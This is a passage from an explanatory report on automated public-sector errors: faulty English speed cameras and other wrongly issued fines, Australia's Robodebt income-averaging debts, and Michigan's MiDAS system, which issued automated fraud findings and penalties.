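In a statement to Parliament on 17 November 2026, which Ames quotes, Madders disclosed that the testing had also found "a potential further issue" with how the cameras might activate in specific circumstances, caused by the same 2019 upgrade. The Home Office decided to revoke the system's type approval, which in effect made the cameras unusable for catching speeding drivers (Jervis, 2026, *154 speed cameras deactivated after drivers are wrongly fined*). National Highways had bought the system on condition that it kept its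 approval, so it moved to end its enforcement contract with the supplier, Verra Mobility, and began considering legal action.

The second fault makes the mass cancellation of 2025 look wiser than it did at the time. If the police had dropped only the cases with the known delay and prosecuted the rest, they would have relied on cameras that the Home Office no longer trusts. But Madders called the second fault only a potential issue, and his quoted statement does not show that it led to any wrongful fines.

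Revoking approval removes the correct readings along with the wrong ones. Ames points out that safety on these roads depends on drivers obeying variable limits and the red crosses that close a lane. Police can still use patrols, mobile cameras and average-speed cameras, but these were already available before the fixed cameras were switched off.

### Faults in the camera, the paperwork and the law

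Camera fines can fail for reasons very unlike a delayed sign. The cases below involve different errors, so some of the drivers had done something wrong and others had not.

| Place | What went wrong | Scale | Had the driver broken a rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| England, variable limits | Camera and sign were out of step | About 2,650 wrong activations | No, if the limit had risen; if it had fallen, the driver had too little time to slow down |
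| Ireland | Defects in two fixed cameras | 1,871 and 914 notices | Uncertain |
| Singapore | A wrong reading or setting | 1,523 tickets | Uncertain |
| Colorado Springs, United States | Drivers paid twice | Over 2,000 double charges | Probably, but they owed the money only once |
| A20, London | The speed limit was invalid | About 66,000 fines in doubt | Not the 40 mph limit |
| South Australia | Unspecified "non-compliance" | 8,000 fines | Unknown |

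The Irish case is the clearest example of defective equipment. Ireland's state auditor reported on the two cameras in September 2026, and their faults invalidated fines worth hundreds of thousands of euros and led to the removal of penalty points (Cunningham, 2026, *C&AG*). The two cameras produced about as many invalid notices as England's 154 cameras produced wrong activations.

A defective camera can affect some drivers more than others. A fault in what was then Britain's busiest speed camera particularly affected owners of vans, SUVs, motorhomes and other taller vehicles, according to RAC's *Drivers call for refunds*. A test that used only ordinary cars might have missed the fault.

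In Colorado Springs, the mistake was a double charge, made after the camera had taken its photograph. A double charge is not evidence of whether the photograph was accurate. It is comparatively easy to find, because the same payment appears twice in the accounts. The driver can also see it on a bank statement, whereas an English driver could not check a sign that had changed weeks earlier.

The A20 case involves by far the most fines, though nobody has blamed the cameras. A court found that the 40 mph limit between Sidcup and Swanley was invalid, according to BriefTea's *Court finds A20 40mph limit was invalid, putting 66,000 fines in doubt*, a short summary of a GB News report from November 2026. The drivers had each received a £100 fine and three points. If all 66,000 fines were cancelled, refunds would total £6.6 million before any compensation. The summary is thin evidence for the details,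 and a ruling that puts fines in doubt does not by itself cancel them.

If the ruling holds, the cameras correctly recorded drivers exceeding 40 mph, but the 40 mph limit had no legal force. More accurate cameras would not have helped, nor would a reviewer with a clear photograph, who would naturally assume the posted limit was valid. Philadelphia's refunds also resulted from an invalid rule or sign.

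South Australian police withdrew 8,000 speeding fines worth 4.7 million Australian dollars (nearly 590 dollars each) in November 2026 because of a "non-compliance issue" with mobile cameras, according to Cedar News' *Technical issue leads SA Police to withdraw 8,000 speeding fines* (2026). A camera can break a rule about certification or paperwork and still measure speed accurately, so the withdrawal shows that the police could not rely on the fines, but not that the drivers had kept to the limit.

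### One fault, repeated

A camera system repeats its mistake whenever the same conditions occur, which is how a single upgrade could produce errors across 22 police force areas. The repetition also made it possible for National Highways to search its records for those errors later. A police officer's mistakes in reading a speed gun may vary from day to day, and nobody can go back years later and list every driver they affected.

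Wrongly issued fines are easier to find when the fault is constant. An invalid speed limit affects every fine issued under it, so an authority can cancel the whole batch without looking at individual cases. The delay in England appeared only around a change of limit, which made the errors harder to notice and to separate from correct readings. Engineers had to compare the time of each camera activation with the time the sign changed. Without records of both times, the police would have had to refund either everyone or no one.

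Authorities can easily reverse fines and licence points in bulk because they know exactly what they imposed, but other losses vary from driver to driver. Some of those fined on the A20 faced losing their licences or jobs, according to BriefTea. In England's variable-limit case, an MP asked whether the government had set aside money for lost interest and higher insurance premiums. Parallel Parliament's *Speed Limits* (2026) records Lightwood's answer that National Highways would consider each claim "on a case by case basis", so a driver whose insurance had gone up because of a computer error would have to provide evidence and wait for an official to assess it.

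## Robodebt: how averaged income created debts in Australia

Australian unemployment and student benefits depend on a person's earnings in each fortnight, but the tax office usually had only a figure for the whole year. Robodebt estimated fortnightly earnings by averaging the annual figure across fortnights.

### What officials did before 2015

The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits under the name Centrelink, had been comparing its records with the tax office's wage data since 2004. The comparisons revealed about 300,000 discrepancies a year, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, and officials investigated the roughly 20,000 that looked most serious.

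A compliance officer read the file and contacted the person. If the discrepancy remained, the officer sent a legal notice requiring payslips, and could then use statutory powers to get payroll records from the employer. The officer entered the pay for each fortnight into a calculator to check whether the department had overpaid. Staff could average a yearly figure only after trying "every possible means" of getting the actual fortnightly amounts. Their guidelines warned that averaging over 12 months would give the wrong result for someone who had worked only part of the year.

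| Task | Before 2015 | Under Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing cases | Officials took about 20,000 high-risk discrepancies a year | The department planned to pursue hundreds of thousands, going back to 2010–11 |
| Finding out fortnightly pay | An officer asked the person, then the employer | The person had to supply it |
| Filling gaps | Averaging was a last resort | Software averaged automatically |
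| Adding a 10% penalty | An officer considered whether the person had a reasonable excuse | Software added it by default |

The department expected to carry out about 783,000 reviews in 2016–17, nearly 40 times the previous number. It could do so many largely because it no longer contacted employers. The government forecast that the wider budget package would save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly from this measure.

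The forecast relied on the doubtful assumption that hundreds of thousands of unexamined discrepancies, which officials had found from past years, would lead to a similar number of debts. A discrepancy is not necessarily an overpayment, and the department had already examined the most promising files. Those files had probably yielded most of the money, according to the Royal Commission's overview, which Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces.

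Staff began using the new method by hand a year before the online system was ready. From July 2015 they worked through 100,000 cases without asking employers for records, and averaged the tax data when people did not reply. The online system applied this faulty rule much faster, and from September 2016 the department sent out 20,000 letters a week.

### From a letter to a debt

The first letter gave the person 21 days to "confirm" their earnings on a government website. If they did not, the department sent a reminder. It sent these letters to an online government account or to the last address it had, though many recipients had stopped claiming years earlier and had since moved.

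Until January 2017 the letters contained no telephone number for the compliance team. The Royal Commission found that staff had left the number out, after taking advice on "behavioural insights", so that people would have to respond online. The savings depended on keeping people away from officials.

People who did go online needed pay records they had little reason to have kept, since the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. Some former employers had closed, and others were unhelpful. Unlike the people who received its letters, the department could have compelled employers to produce the records.

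The software averaged the income of people who did not reply, left gaps, or gave figures that the department considered unreasonable and could not verify. It also averaged the income of anyone who accepted the tax office's total, including people who were trying to cooperate. A casual security guard, whom the ombudsman calls Mr S, had claimed benefits only in periods when he had no work. He confirmed the correct yearly total shown on the screen. The software averaged it and produced a debt of $3,777.43, which the department reduced to zero after he supplied more details.

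Having the right documents did not always help either. Ms D had payslips and a diary of her working hours, but she could not find anywhere on the website to enter her fortnightly pay. She asked for a reassessment and received a text message at 2 am the next day saying that the original decision stood. An official later recalculated the debt from her payslips and reduced it from $2,203.24 to $332.21.

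The department should have expected this from its 2015 pilot, in which only about 40% of people made contact after the first letter, and half of those went ahead with the tax office's figures. By 27 January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, or 76% of those who had been through the online system.

The debt notice did not explain the calculation. The debt could include a 10% penalty, which the department called a recovery fee. By law, the penalty applied to people who, without a reasonable excuse, had failed to provide information about their income or had knowingly or recklessly given false information. The software added it when someone did not reply, even if they had never received the letter. It did the same when someone said that no personal factors had affected their ability to declare their income, which a person who had reported everything correctly might well say.

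The department recovered debts from people still on benefits by deducting money from their payments. It told former recipients to set up a repayment plan, and if they did not, it could pass the debt to a private collection agency and take their tax refund. Ms G received her debt notice a few days before giving birth. Her baby was ill in hospital, and by the time she could deal with the debt, the software had already referred it to a collector. The department eventually reduced the debt from $2,914.20 to $610.07.

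The online system also had ordinary software faults. It sometimes deleted earnings people had already declared, and it could count the same wages twice if the employer's name differed between the two records. This could happen when someone had told Centrelink that they worked at "Maccas", an Australian nickname for McDonald's that an official would probably have recognised.

### The arithmetic of averaging

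In its simplest form, the calculation was:

assumed fortnightly income = annual income ÷ 26

Suppose someone earns $2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, loses the job, and spends the next 13 fortnights on benefits with no earnings. They correctly report zero income for each fortnight on benefits. The tax office's total for the year is $26,000, which averages to $1,000 a fortnight over 26 fortnights.

Suppose also that a recipient can earn $100 a fortnight without losing any benefit, then loses 50 cents of benefit for each further dollar. Real income tests have more steps, but this simple one shows the problem.

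| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income per fortnight | $2,000 | $0 |
| Averaged income per fortnight | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Supposed overpayment per fortnight | None, as no benefit was paid | ($1,000 − $100) × 0.5 = $450 |

Over 13 fortnights, the supposed overpayment is 13 × $450 = $5,850. The 10% penalty raises it to $6,435. The person reported correctly every fortnight and owes nothing.

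A second person earns $1,000 in all 26 fortnights, claims benefits for 13 of them and reports no income. This person has the same annual total and declared earnings as the first, so the software calculates the same debt of $5,850, but this time the debt is real. The two totals are therefore not enough to distinguish the honest person from the one who hid their wages.

Averaging gives the right answer when someone earns the same amount in every fortnight of the period over which the income is spread. That period was not always a full year. The software used the employment dates that the employer had given the tax office, so in the first example, an employer who had recorded the job as lasting 13 fortnights would have prevented the false debt:

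$26,000 ÷ 13 = $2,000 in each working fortnight, and nothing afterwards

But employers did not have to give dates more precise than the financial year, which in Australia runs from July to June. Ms H had left her job in November 2010, but the tax data showed her working there until the following June. The software spread her wages across the whole year, and she received a notice for a debt of $5,874.53, which the department later reduced to zero. A student who worked for two weeks in each holiday could have a similar problem if the employer reported a single job lasting from the first shift to the last.

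Averaging could also hide a real debt. Someone on benefits all year might earn $200 in each of 13 fortnights, earn nothing in the other 13 and declare none of it. Under the simplified test, they have been overpaid by $50 in each working fortnight, or $650 in total. But their average income is $100 a fortnight, which is within the free allowance, so the calculated debt is zero. The ombudsman asked whether the department had estimated how many debts would be too high and how many too low, and it had not.

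Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher, later examined benefit data from 2010–11 to 2018–19 for the Royal Commission. Among recipients with earnings, he writes in Austaxpolicy, fewer than 3% of those on youth payments had a stable income across the financial year. The share was around 5% for the main unemployment benefit and between 5% and 10% for parenting payments. Among those whose income varied, more than 80% had periods when it differed from their average by over $200 a fortnight.

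These percentages show that averaging income over a full year was a poor guess for nearly everyone it was likely to affect. Many people claimed benefits because their income had changed. The percentages can't be used directly as an error rate, because some employers supplied accurate dates and some people supplied payslips.

### Why the law required the actual fortnight

The Social Security Act bases a person's benefit on their income in each fortnight, because the money is meant to arrive when they need it. Someone who loses a job in January has rent to pay in January, whatever they earned the previous August. Income tax is calculated on a yearly total, so the tax office did not need to collect fortnightly figures.

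To recover an overpayment, the department had to show that the person had earned more in a particular fortnight than it had allowed for. Averaging a yearly total could not show this without other evidence that the person's pay was steady. The penalty had an even weaker basis because it also required a finding that the person had failed to report their income properly.

The department argued that it averaged income only as a last resort, using the best information available, after people had had a chance to correct it. This argument has some force, because an agency can't let people escape a genuine debt by ignoring its letters. But better information was often available from the employer, and the department had chosen to stop asking for it. Australia's Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser on such questions, rejected the argument in September 2019. He advised that averaged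 data could not prove a debt without evidence that the person had earned a consistent fortnightly income over exactly the periods the employer had reported.

### How the early legal advice was set aside

Human Services set out the main features of the scheme in June 2014 without identifying the law as an obstacle, according to LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings*. When the separate Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, took advice that November, its in-house lawyers were concerned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. Its policy staff pointed out that debts calculated this way might be wrong.

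Ministers received a brief version of the warning in February 2015, when Human Services sent them a minute noting that the income-matching proposal would need a change in the law. Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, signed it on 20 February and agreed that the two departments should work on the necessary changes.

By 3 March the draft proposal for Cabinet stated that no legislation was needed. It did not mention averaging and falsely said that the method of assessing income would not change. A Cabinet committee approved it on 25 March. The expected number of reviews was still 866,857, and the Royal Commission did not find it credible that anyone closely involved could have believed the plan had fundamentally changed.

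Because the scheme covered payments from earlier years, a law authorising averaging would have had to change retrospectively what people had been entitled to when they received the money. The Royal Commission was sure that such a law would have met opposition in Parliament and outside it.

By January 2017 newspapers were reporting many debts that were demonstrably wrong, and the ombudsman was investigating. Social Services obtained new advice from an in-house lawyer that averaging was allowed as a last resort, but the lawyer cited no legislation or court decision. Officials gave the ombudsman the new advice but at first withheld the old advice. When pressed, they said Human Services had since changed the scheme to let people correct the tax data, but this had been part of the plan from the start.

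The ombudsman reported in April 2017 that the debts were accurate "based on the information which is available" to the department. This was true in the narrow sense that the software's arithmetic was correct. The ombudsman did not question whether the law allowed the department to rely on the result, but ministers cited the report for the next two years as proof that the scheme was lawful.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) concluded that one official intentionally misled Social Services staff preparing the Cabinet submission, and that another intentionally misled the ombudsman. It cleared four other people, including Morrison, of corrupt conduct.

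The department made the website easier to use in February 2017. It also gave people 28 days to reply after receiving the letter, accepted bank statements and stopped adding the penalty automatically for those who replied. These changes probably spared some people from averaging, but the department still averaged the income of those who did not respond.

Another warning came in August 2018, when the law firm Clayton Utz advised in a draft that the method was not permissible. Social Services never had the draft finalised and did not act on it. Tribunal members had also been cancelling individual debts for the same reason. The government stopped raising debts solely from averaged data in November 2019, when it was about to lose a court case.

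### The effects on recipients

Many people first heard of their debt from a collection agency. Others spent weeks finding old payslips and waiting on the phone to prove they owed little or nothing. The Royal Commission believed that some had paid money they did not owe because, for practical or psychological reasons, they could not prove the debt was wrong.

The debt recovery process could itself cause harm, as the ombudsman's account of Ms C shows. She was a former student who had worked casually for several employers, and she was told she owed $4,386.09, which the department later reduced to $507.55. She missed shifts because she was spending hours on the phone to Centrelink, then lost her job and began having suicidal thoughts. The department had not classed her as vulnerable when it selected her case, and her distress may well have begun with the debt.

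Some people died by suicide, including Rhys Cauzzo, 28, who died in January 2017 while Centrelink was pursuing him for debts. The human services minister, Alan Tudge, wrote to Cauzzo's mother that the department had handled the case "appropriately, professionally and sensitively", a claim the Royal Commission found misleading, according to Osborne in *Minister, officials ignored robodebt deaths and harm*.

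By July 2017 Tudge knew of at least two suicides in which the family had identified the scheme as a factor. The departments may have reviewed the individual cases, but the Royal Commission found that the deaths did not lead them to examine the scheme as a whole. Tudge denied being indifferent and said it was standard practice to investigate every suicide linked to Centrelink.

The inquiry knew of at least three suicides connected with the scheme and was "confident that these were not the only tragedies of the kind" (RNZ, 2023). An exact number would be very hard to establish because suicide rarely has a single cause.

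Some people who received debt notices had been overpaid. Ms D and Ms G still owed several hundred dollars after officials had seen their payslips. But they could not tell from the notice how much of the debt was genuine. Some of the real overpayments may also have been less than the cost of recovering them.

### How many people and how much money

Published totals for Robodebt differ because they count different things. The clearest are in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), a Federal Court of Australia judgment on a proposed settlement of the recipients' class action. The court found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and had recovered about $751 million from about 381,000 of them.

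Around 52,000 people therefore received an unlawful debt but paid nothing. The government claimed an average of about $4,070 per person, and those who made payments paid about $1,970 on average.

| Published figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 866,857 | Possible overpayments flagged for the first three financial years, before any review |
| About 433,000 people | Everyone who received an unlawful debt based on averaging |
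| About 381,000 people | Those who paid some or all of it |
| $1.763 billion, or $1.751 billion | The total value of the debts |
| $751 million, $746 million or $721 million | The money that people had paid, and that the government had to refund |
| $398 million | Debts the government agreed to drop, as counted in November 2020 |

The $751 million in refunds is part of the $1.763 billion in withdrawn claims, so adding them together counts the same money twice. This is an easy mistake because ZDNet's *Federal Court approves AU$112m compensation in settlement for robo-debt failure* lists the two figures one after the other. The government had claimed the remaining $1 billion or so but never collected it.

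Small differences between the totals, such as $746 million in the Royal Commission's report and $751 million in the court's judgment, probably reflect different counting dates. The $721 million is an earlier figure for refunds. The $398 million is harder to explain because it is far less than the $1 billion left uncollected, though it may cover only some of the debts.

The $1.763 billion is the total value of debts that had no proper legal basis. It may be more than the amount by which those debts were overstated, because the government cancelled each debt in full, including any part that payslips might have confirmed. Compensation was separate from the refunds.

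### The tax office's letters to employers

Australians now compare government letters that rely on matched data to Robodebt. In 2026 they made that comparison about letters the Australian Taxation Office sent to employers.

Australian employers must pay superannuation, which funds their workers' retirement, and they owe an extra charge if they pay late or too little. In September 2026, accountants were complaining about a wave of letters telling small businesses that they owed this charge. One accountant thought the tax office might have made a "fundamental failing" (Tse, 2026, *‘Aggressive’ SGC letters from the ATO come rolling in*). By late October, the office was facing questions in Parliament about alleged data-matching failures behind the letters (Tse, 2026, *ATO faces the music over alleged incorrect SGC data saga*).

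The tax office replied that it did not use AI to make compliance decisions or to determine what a taxpayer owed (Santhebennur, 2026, *ATO denies using AI for taxpayer obligations*). This does not settle the comparison, because Robodebt did not use AI to decide what people owed either. The comparison depends more on how the tax office checks a mismatch and what happens to an employer who does not answer.

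On 12 November the office published figures showing that employers fail to pay more than $7 billion of the about $120 billion in superannuation they owe each year. It also reported collecting $2.2 billion in liabilities. Five days later the treasurer, Jim Chalmers, confirmed that the office had paused the letters "as they improve those processes", Tse wrote in *ATO claps back at ‘Robodebt’ allegations* (2026).

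The unpaid billions are a good reason to pursue employers, since the money belongs to their workers. But neither that total nor the number of complaints indicates how many of the letters were wrong. Employers are better placed to answer than most Robodebt recipients were, because they run the payroll and should have the records, though a small business may have to pay an accountant to find them. A week after the pause, one business owner predicted that "robo-tax" would not go away, and that small businesses and their suppliers would bear the brunt (Santhebennur, *ATO’s ‘robo-tax ain’t going to go away’*, 2026).

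## MiDAS: how Michigan's system found fraud by default

From October 2013 to August 2015, MiDAS, the computer system of Michigan's unemployment agency, automatically treated people as fraudsters if they did not answer a questionnaire in time or ticked the wrong box on it. The penalty could be four times the debt, compared with the 10% that Robodebt added to many of its debts.

Much of what is known about the rules comes from *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, a lawsuit by five former claimants. In a December 2020 ruling, a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". It followed "logic trees", branching rules that the agency had written in advance. The ruling came before any trial, so the two sides still disputed some of the facts in it.

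### From a discrepancy to a finding of fraud

MiDAS looked for differences between the earnings that people claiming unemployment benefit reported each week and the wages that employers reported paying them. An employer could also trigger a case by objecting to a claim, for example by saying that the worker had quit. Steve Gray, a law professor at the University of Michigan, told Bridge Magazine that any disagreement about the amount earned, the dates or the reason for leaving could end in a fraud finding.

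Some of these differences were trivial. Theresa Martin, whose case appears in Northern Express' *Unemployed and Under Attack* (2016), had a part-time job while she claimed benefits. Her employer paid her every two weeks, so she reported half of each payment as her weekly income. The employer reported what she had earned each week. If she earned $100 one week and $200 the next, she would have reported $150 for each, so both weekly figures would have been off by $50 but the total would have been correct. MiDAS recorded this as fraud, and the agency demanded almost $9,000 from Martin, who had received about $2,000 in benefits.

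After MiDAS flagged a discrepancy, the case went through these steps:

1. MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire.
2. The claimant had 10 days to answer online, or 14 days by post.
3. If no answer came, or if the claimant chose certain answers, MiDAS recorded intentional fraud, usually at night.
4. It issued three notices together, which started a 30-day period for an appeal.
5. If the claimant did not appeal, it sent a demand for the benefits, a penalty and interest.
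6. If the claimant did not pay, it asked the state and federal tax authorities to hand over any tax refund.
7. If that did not cover the debt, the agency took part of the person's wages.

Employees could carry out any stage except producing the questionnaire. The file showed the word "batch" beside each stage the computer completed and an employee's name beside the others. The companies that helped build MiDAS pointed to those names and called auto-adjudication a "myth". But employees had to follow the same logic trees as the computer, so a claimant who did not reply got the same result from either. In the case of Michelle Davison, one of the five who sued, employees' names appear beside all but one of the stages in the relevant period. The agency still found fraud after she did not answer a questionnaire sent to an old address, and she later won her appeal.

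### Spreading a quarter's wages over 13 weeks

Michigan also used income averaging, which its officials called income spreading, but over the 13 weeks of a quarter instead of a whole year:

assumed weekly income = wages for the quarter ÷ 13

Kevin Grifka, an electrician, lost his job in February 2014. According to a lawsuit that Bridge Magazine describes, he had earned $9,407.13 that quarter, all of it before the layoff. Averaged over the whole quarter, that came to about $723.63 a week, so he appeared to have been working while he claimed benefits. The agency demanded nearly $13,000. Grifka had his pay stubs and a layoff notice from his union, but he could not get the finding changed in three visits to the agency's office.

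The notice sent to Khadija Cole, another of the five, shows the same method. It listed wages of exactly $733.45 for every week from 5 April to 28 June 2014, and an overpayment of exactly $362 for each:

13 × $362 = $4,706 in benefits
4 × $4,706 = $18,824 in penalties

The total is $23,530, although it appears as $24,530 in the ruling. Identical wages in 13 consecutive weeks are good evidence of averaging, but they don't prove that Cole had earned nothing. She later admitted fraud in a settlement with the agency that let her clear a debt of about $21,600 by paying about $7,500, which would have been a good reason to sign even if she was innocent.

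A consultant had recommended spreading income only when the employer did not respond and the claimant gave no credible figures. Australian officials similarly defended averaging as a last resort. Spreading income over a quarter should usually give a more accurate estimate than spreading it over a year, but it will still be badly wrong for anyone who loses a job mid-quarter.

### A questionnaire about intent

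A fraud finding requires intent, but MiDAS was not programmed to establish it. The system relied on multiple-choice answers, some of which led to a fraud finding even if the claimant also indicated that any false statement was unintentional.

One question asked why claimants had thought they were entitled to benefits. Jennifer Lord, a lawyer for some of the accused, told Bridge Magazine that one of the seven possible answers was "I needed the money", and that MiDAS classed anyone who ticked it as fraudulent. But an honest claimant who had just lost a job would also be likely to need money.

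The form gave people little help in defending themselves. A second ruling in the same case, *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC* (March 2021), quotes the form's opening statement that "a question of eligibility and/or qualification has been raised on this claim". The form did not say what the question was. It warned that the agency would decide on the "available information" if the person did not reply, but did not say that the agency would find fraud. The agency's previous form had stated the facts of the accusation and warned about not replying.

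Like its Australian counterpart, the agency needed a way to deal with people who did not answer its letters. But it could have reclaimed the overpayment and left an investigator to decide whether the person had intended fraud. People fail to answer letters for many reasons, including never having received them.

### Notices that people did not see

Two of the three notices that followed a fraud finding had the same title and form number. One explained why the agency thought it had overpaid. The other said the person had "intentionally misled and/or concealed information", without explaining why the agency believed this. The third listed the amounts. The notices gave the 30-day limit for an appeal, but did not mention that the agency could accept a late appeal if the person had a good reason.

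Claimants who had chosen electronic messages received the questionnaire and the notices in an online account called MiWAM. An email told them to check the account, but according to Patti Jo Cahoo, for whom the lawsuit is named, nothing in it suggested that the message was important. She was no longer claiming benefits and admitted that she sometimes deleted the agency's emails. Teddy Broe had also stopped using his account when his benefits ended. According to the Michigan Supreme Court's decision in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022), he missed the notices there and owed more than $8,000 before he appealed. The agency took his tax refunds in May 2015 and reversed its finding that November.

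Mark Risk, Martin's lawyer, asked an agency caseworker why anyone would check the account after their benefits had ended. The caseworker replied that the rules required it. When Risk asked why the agency sent its later demands for money by post, the caseworker said people were not looking at their accounts. Lynda Robinson, an agency spokeswoman, defended the practice, telling Northern Express that the agency encouraged people to check their accounts for six years after their benefits stopped, which was how long it had to accuse them of fraud.

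Paper letters often went to old addresses. A notice to Davison came back undelivered in November 2014. She gave the agency a new address the next month, but it did not resend the questionnaire. About two weeks later, it sent her a fraud finding.

Some evidence suggests that claimants did receive notice. Someone opened Cahoo's account 22 times between the questionnaire and the fraud finding, and she testified that she had probably seen the documents. Federal appeal judges concluded in 2023 that she and three others had received some notice, and a chance to appeal, before the agency took any money, according to FindLaw's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*. In these cases, there is stronger evidence that the questionnaires were inadequate than that nobody received them.

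Replying on time did not always protect people either. In December 2014, the agency told Grant Bauserman that he owed $19,910, and he protested on time through its website. The agency took his tax refund the following June, then declared its findings void in September. Appeals waiting for a judge peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016).

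### Searching six years of old claims

MiDAS also examined claims made long before it existed. A state lawyer, Peter Kotula, told a judge that the system had examined claims going back six years, to the Great Recession. The Detroit Free Press' *'No remedy' for unemployed falsely accused by Michigan's fraud system* (2017) reported his admission and dated the oldest claims to 2007. The agency said its totals for 2013 to 2015 already included these cases, because MiDAS had made the findings in those years.

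The search covered people who had returned to work and had no reason to expect a letter. Jason Doss learned that he supposedly owed $84,000 when the agency took money from his pay in March 2015. The debt appeared to relate to benefits he received after a manufacturing job about four years earlier. He said he had already argued that case before a judge and won.

Hyon Pak answered three paper questionnaires in September 2012. When two more arrived in October, he took them for duplicates and ignored them. In December 2014 an employee typed his old answers into MiDAS and opened four fraud cases. The computer closed the cases about four hours later, and the agency issued the findings the same day but eventually reversed them.

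### One claimant's debt

Kristen Mendyk received benefits from July 2011 to March 2012. Her employer objected, and the agency sent her questionnaires in July 2012 and on 4 November 2013. Both went to her former address, and she answered neither.

The agency issued three fraud findings, on 4 and 12 November 2013 and 15 January 2014. It issued the first two before the 14-day deadline for answering the second questionnaire, though they may have relied on the unanswered one from 2012. An employee had opened the cases, but the later stages are marked "batch" and followed one another within seconds, between 8 pm and 1 am. A witness for the agency nonetheless said an examiner had made the findings.

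| Mendyk's account | US dollars |
|---|---|
| Benefits reclaimed | 9,355.00 |
| Penalty | 22,702.00 |
| Interest | 691.15 |
| **Total demanded in February 2014** | **32,748.15** |
| Taken from tax refunds and wages, May 2014 to July 2016 | 5,983.71 |

At that rate of collection, paying off the total would have taken about 12 years, even without further interest.

Mendyk admitted that she had reported her wages incorrectly, but said it was a mistake. She may therefore have owed some or all of the $9,355. The penalty, which was more than two-thirds of the bill, depended on the separate claim that she had meant to deceive the agency. Her settlement let her clear a debt of about $23,300 by paying about $6,800.

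According to the U.S. District Court, Michigan's penalty was two to four times the overpayment, depending on whether the overpayment reached $500, though reports often give only the higher figure. Cahoo and Cole were both charged four times, so they owed five times the supposed overpayment before interest. Mendyk's penalty was about 2.4 times her overpayment, and Davison's was only $740 on $6,222. The agency may have applied the penalty to only part of the overpayment in those two cases.

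The fraud label also made people who could not pay ineligible for relief. Nancy DeRocco was losing a quarter of her wages over an alleged overpayment of about $3,000, which penalties and interest had increased to more than $14,000. She asked for a hardship waiver, but the agency refused because her debt was "due to fraud". She filed for bankruptcy in October 2015.

### Why Michigan automated fraud findings

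The agency had good reason to improve its checks. Unemployment in Michigan had peaked at 15.3%, and the state cut its spending by $3 billion between 2009 and 2011, Carr writes. The agency was deep in debt to the federal government. Auditors estimated that missed overpayments and fraud had cost $260 million, according to Michigan Public's *Audit uncovers costly mistakes and fraud at unemployment office* (2011).

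Bridge Magazine reports that the agency had also laid off 400 full-time and part-time employees, a third of its workforce, about a year before it installed the $47 million system. Robinson said the agency automated fraud detection to free up resources for helping people who qualified for benefits.

The agency hired CSG Government Solutions, a Chicago consulting company, to help plan the project. The resulting invitation to bidders specified a system that could "automatically adjudicate all issue types without staff intervention", including cases where someone had not answered a questionnaire. CSG also recommended income spreading, and advised the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because they thought doing so was too harsh on claimants.

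Some of CSG's other advice would have protected people. CSG recommended that the questionnaire state clearly that it concerned fraud and show how much money was at stake. It also proposed that MiDAS only recommend decisions, for an examiner to review. An examiner who disagreed would have needed a manager's approval, so accepting the recommendation would have been easier, but somebody would at least have looked at the file. The agency did not adopt these safeguards.

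FAST Enterprises, a software company, signed a contract in August 2011 to adapt its existing product for Michigan. It configured almost every part of MiDAS, trained staff and built the letter templates. Witnesses disagreed about whether its employees had also helped write the letters' text. The agency alone controlled the logic trees, and both companies argued that this made the agency responsible for the results.

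People inside the agency also objected. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer and former director who worked on its policies, testified that he had recommended against using logic trees for fraud findings and that his advice "went unheeded". He wanted each finding to rest on substantial evidence.

### The penalty fund

The agency made 7,164 fraud findings in 2013, 23,385 in 2014 and 25,472 in 2015, according to figures that Bridge Magazine took from a University of Michigan analysis. The search of old claims probably accounts for some of the increase, since it added cases from several earlier years.

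The penalties and interest went into a separate account. Its balance grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, according to Michigan Public's *State review*. MiDAS can't explain all of the growth, because annual fraud findings had already risen from 2,822 in 2009 to 10,535 in 2012, before the system existed. Nobody had established how much of the money came from people who had done nothing wrong.

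The state could spend the penalty money more freely than the employers' contributions that pay for benefits. It normally used the penalty account to run the department that oversaw the unemployment agency, and in December 2016 legislators took $10 million from it to help balance the state budget. The officials responsible for finding fraud therefore worked for a department that benefited from the penalties and had little financial reason to question a sudden increase in fraud findings. This doesn't prove that anyone wrote the rules to raise money.

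### The return of staff and the replacement of MiDAS

Sharon Moffet-Massey, who became the agency's director in April 2014, switched off automatic fraud findings in August 2015. She testified that employees had told her MiDAS was labeling problems such as late filing as fraud, when they would not normally involve fraud. From then on, according to the agency, trained staff investigated each case and contacted the claimant or the employer if they needed more information.

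The agency had just stopped the practice but still defended it. When a federal labour official warned in September 2015 that an automated system was not allowed to make fraud findings, Moffet-Massey replied that her staff had found no such limit in the regulations. The U.S. Department of Labor formally ruled against the agency that November. A state review later found that 93% of the automated findings it examined were wrong. The agency announced in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) that a further review was reversing 47.5%. In January 2017 Michigan's governor signed a law requiring human verification of fraud findings.

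MiDAS stayed in use for about another decade, and it later made errors in the opposite direction. State auditors found that the agency had set penalties too low in 49.4% of cases over a 20-month period, partly because it had not programmed the software correctly, according to Michigan Capitol Confidential. The auditors estimated that the agency might have missed $840 million in penalties.

In 2022 the agency chose the consulting company Deloitte to build a replacement. The agency said in its announcement, *Unemployment agency chooses Deloitte to replace UIA's aging computer system* (2022), that the old system made it hard to process claims when the economy changed quickly, as in the pandemic. Bridge Michigan reported that the new system would cost $78 million over ten years and that the agency wanted it running by 2025.

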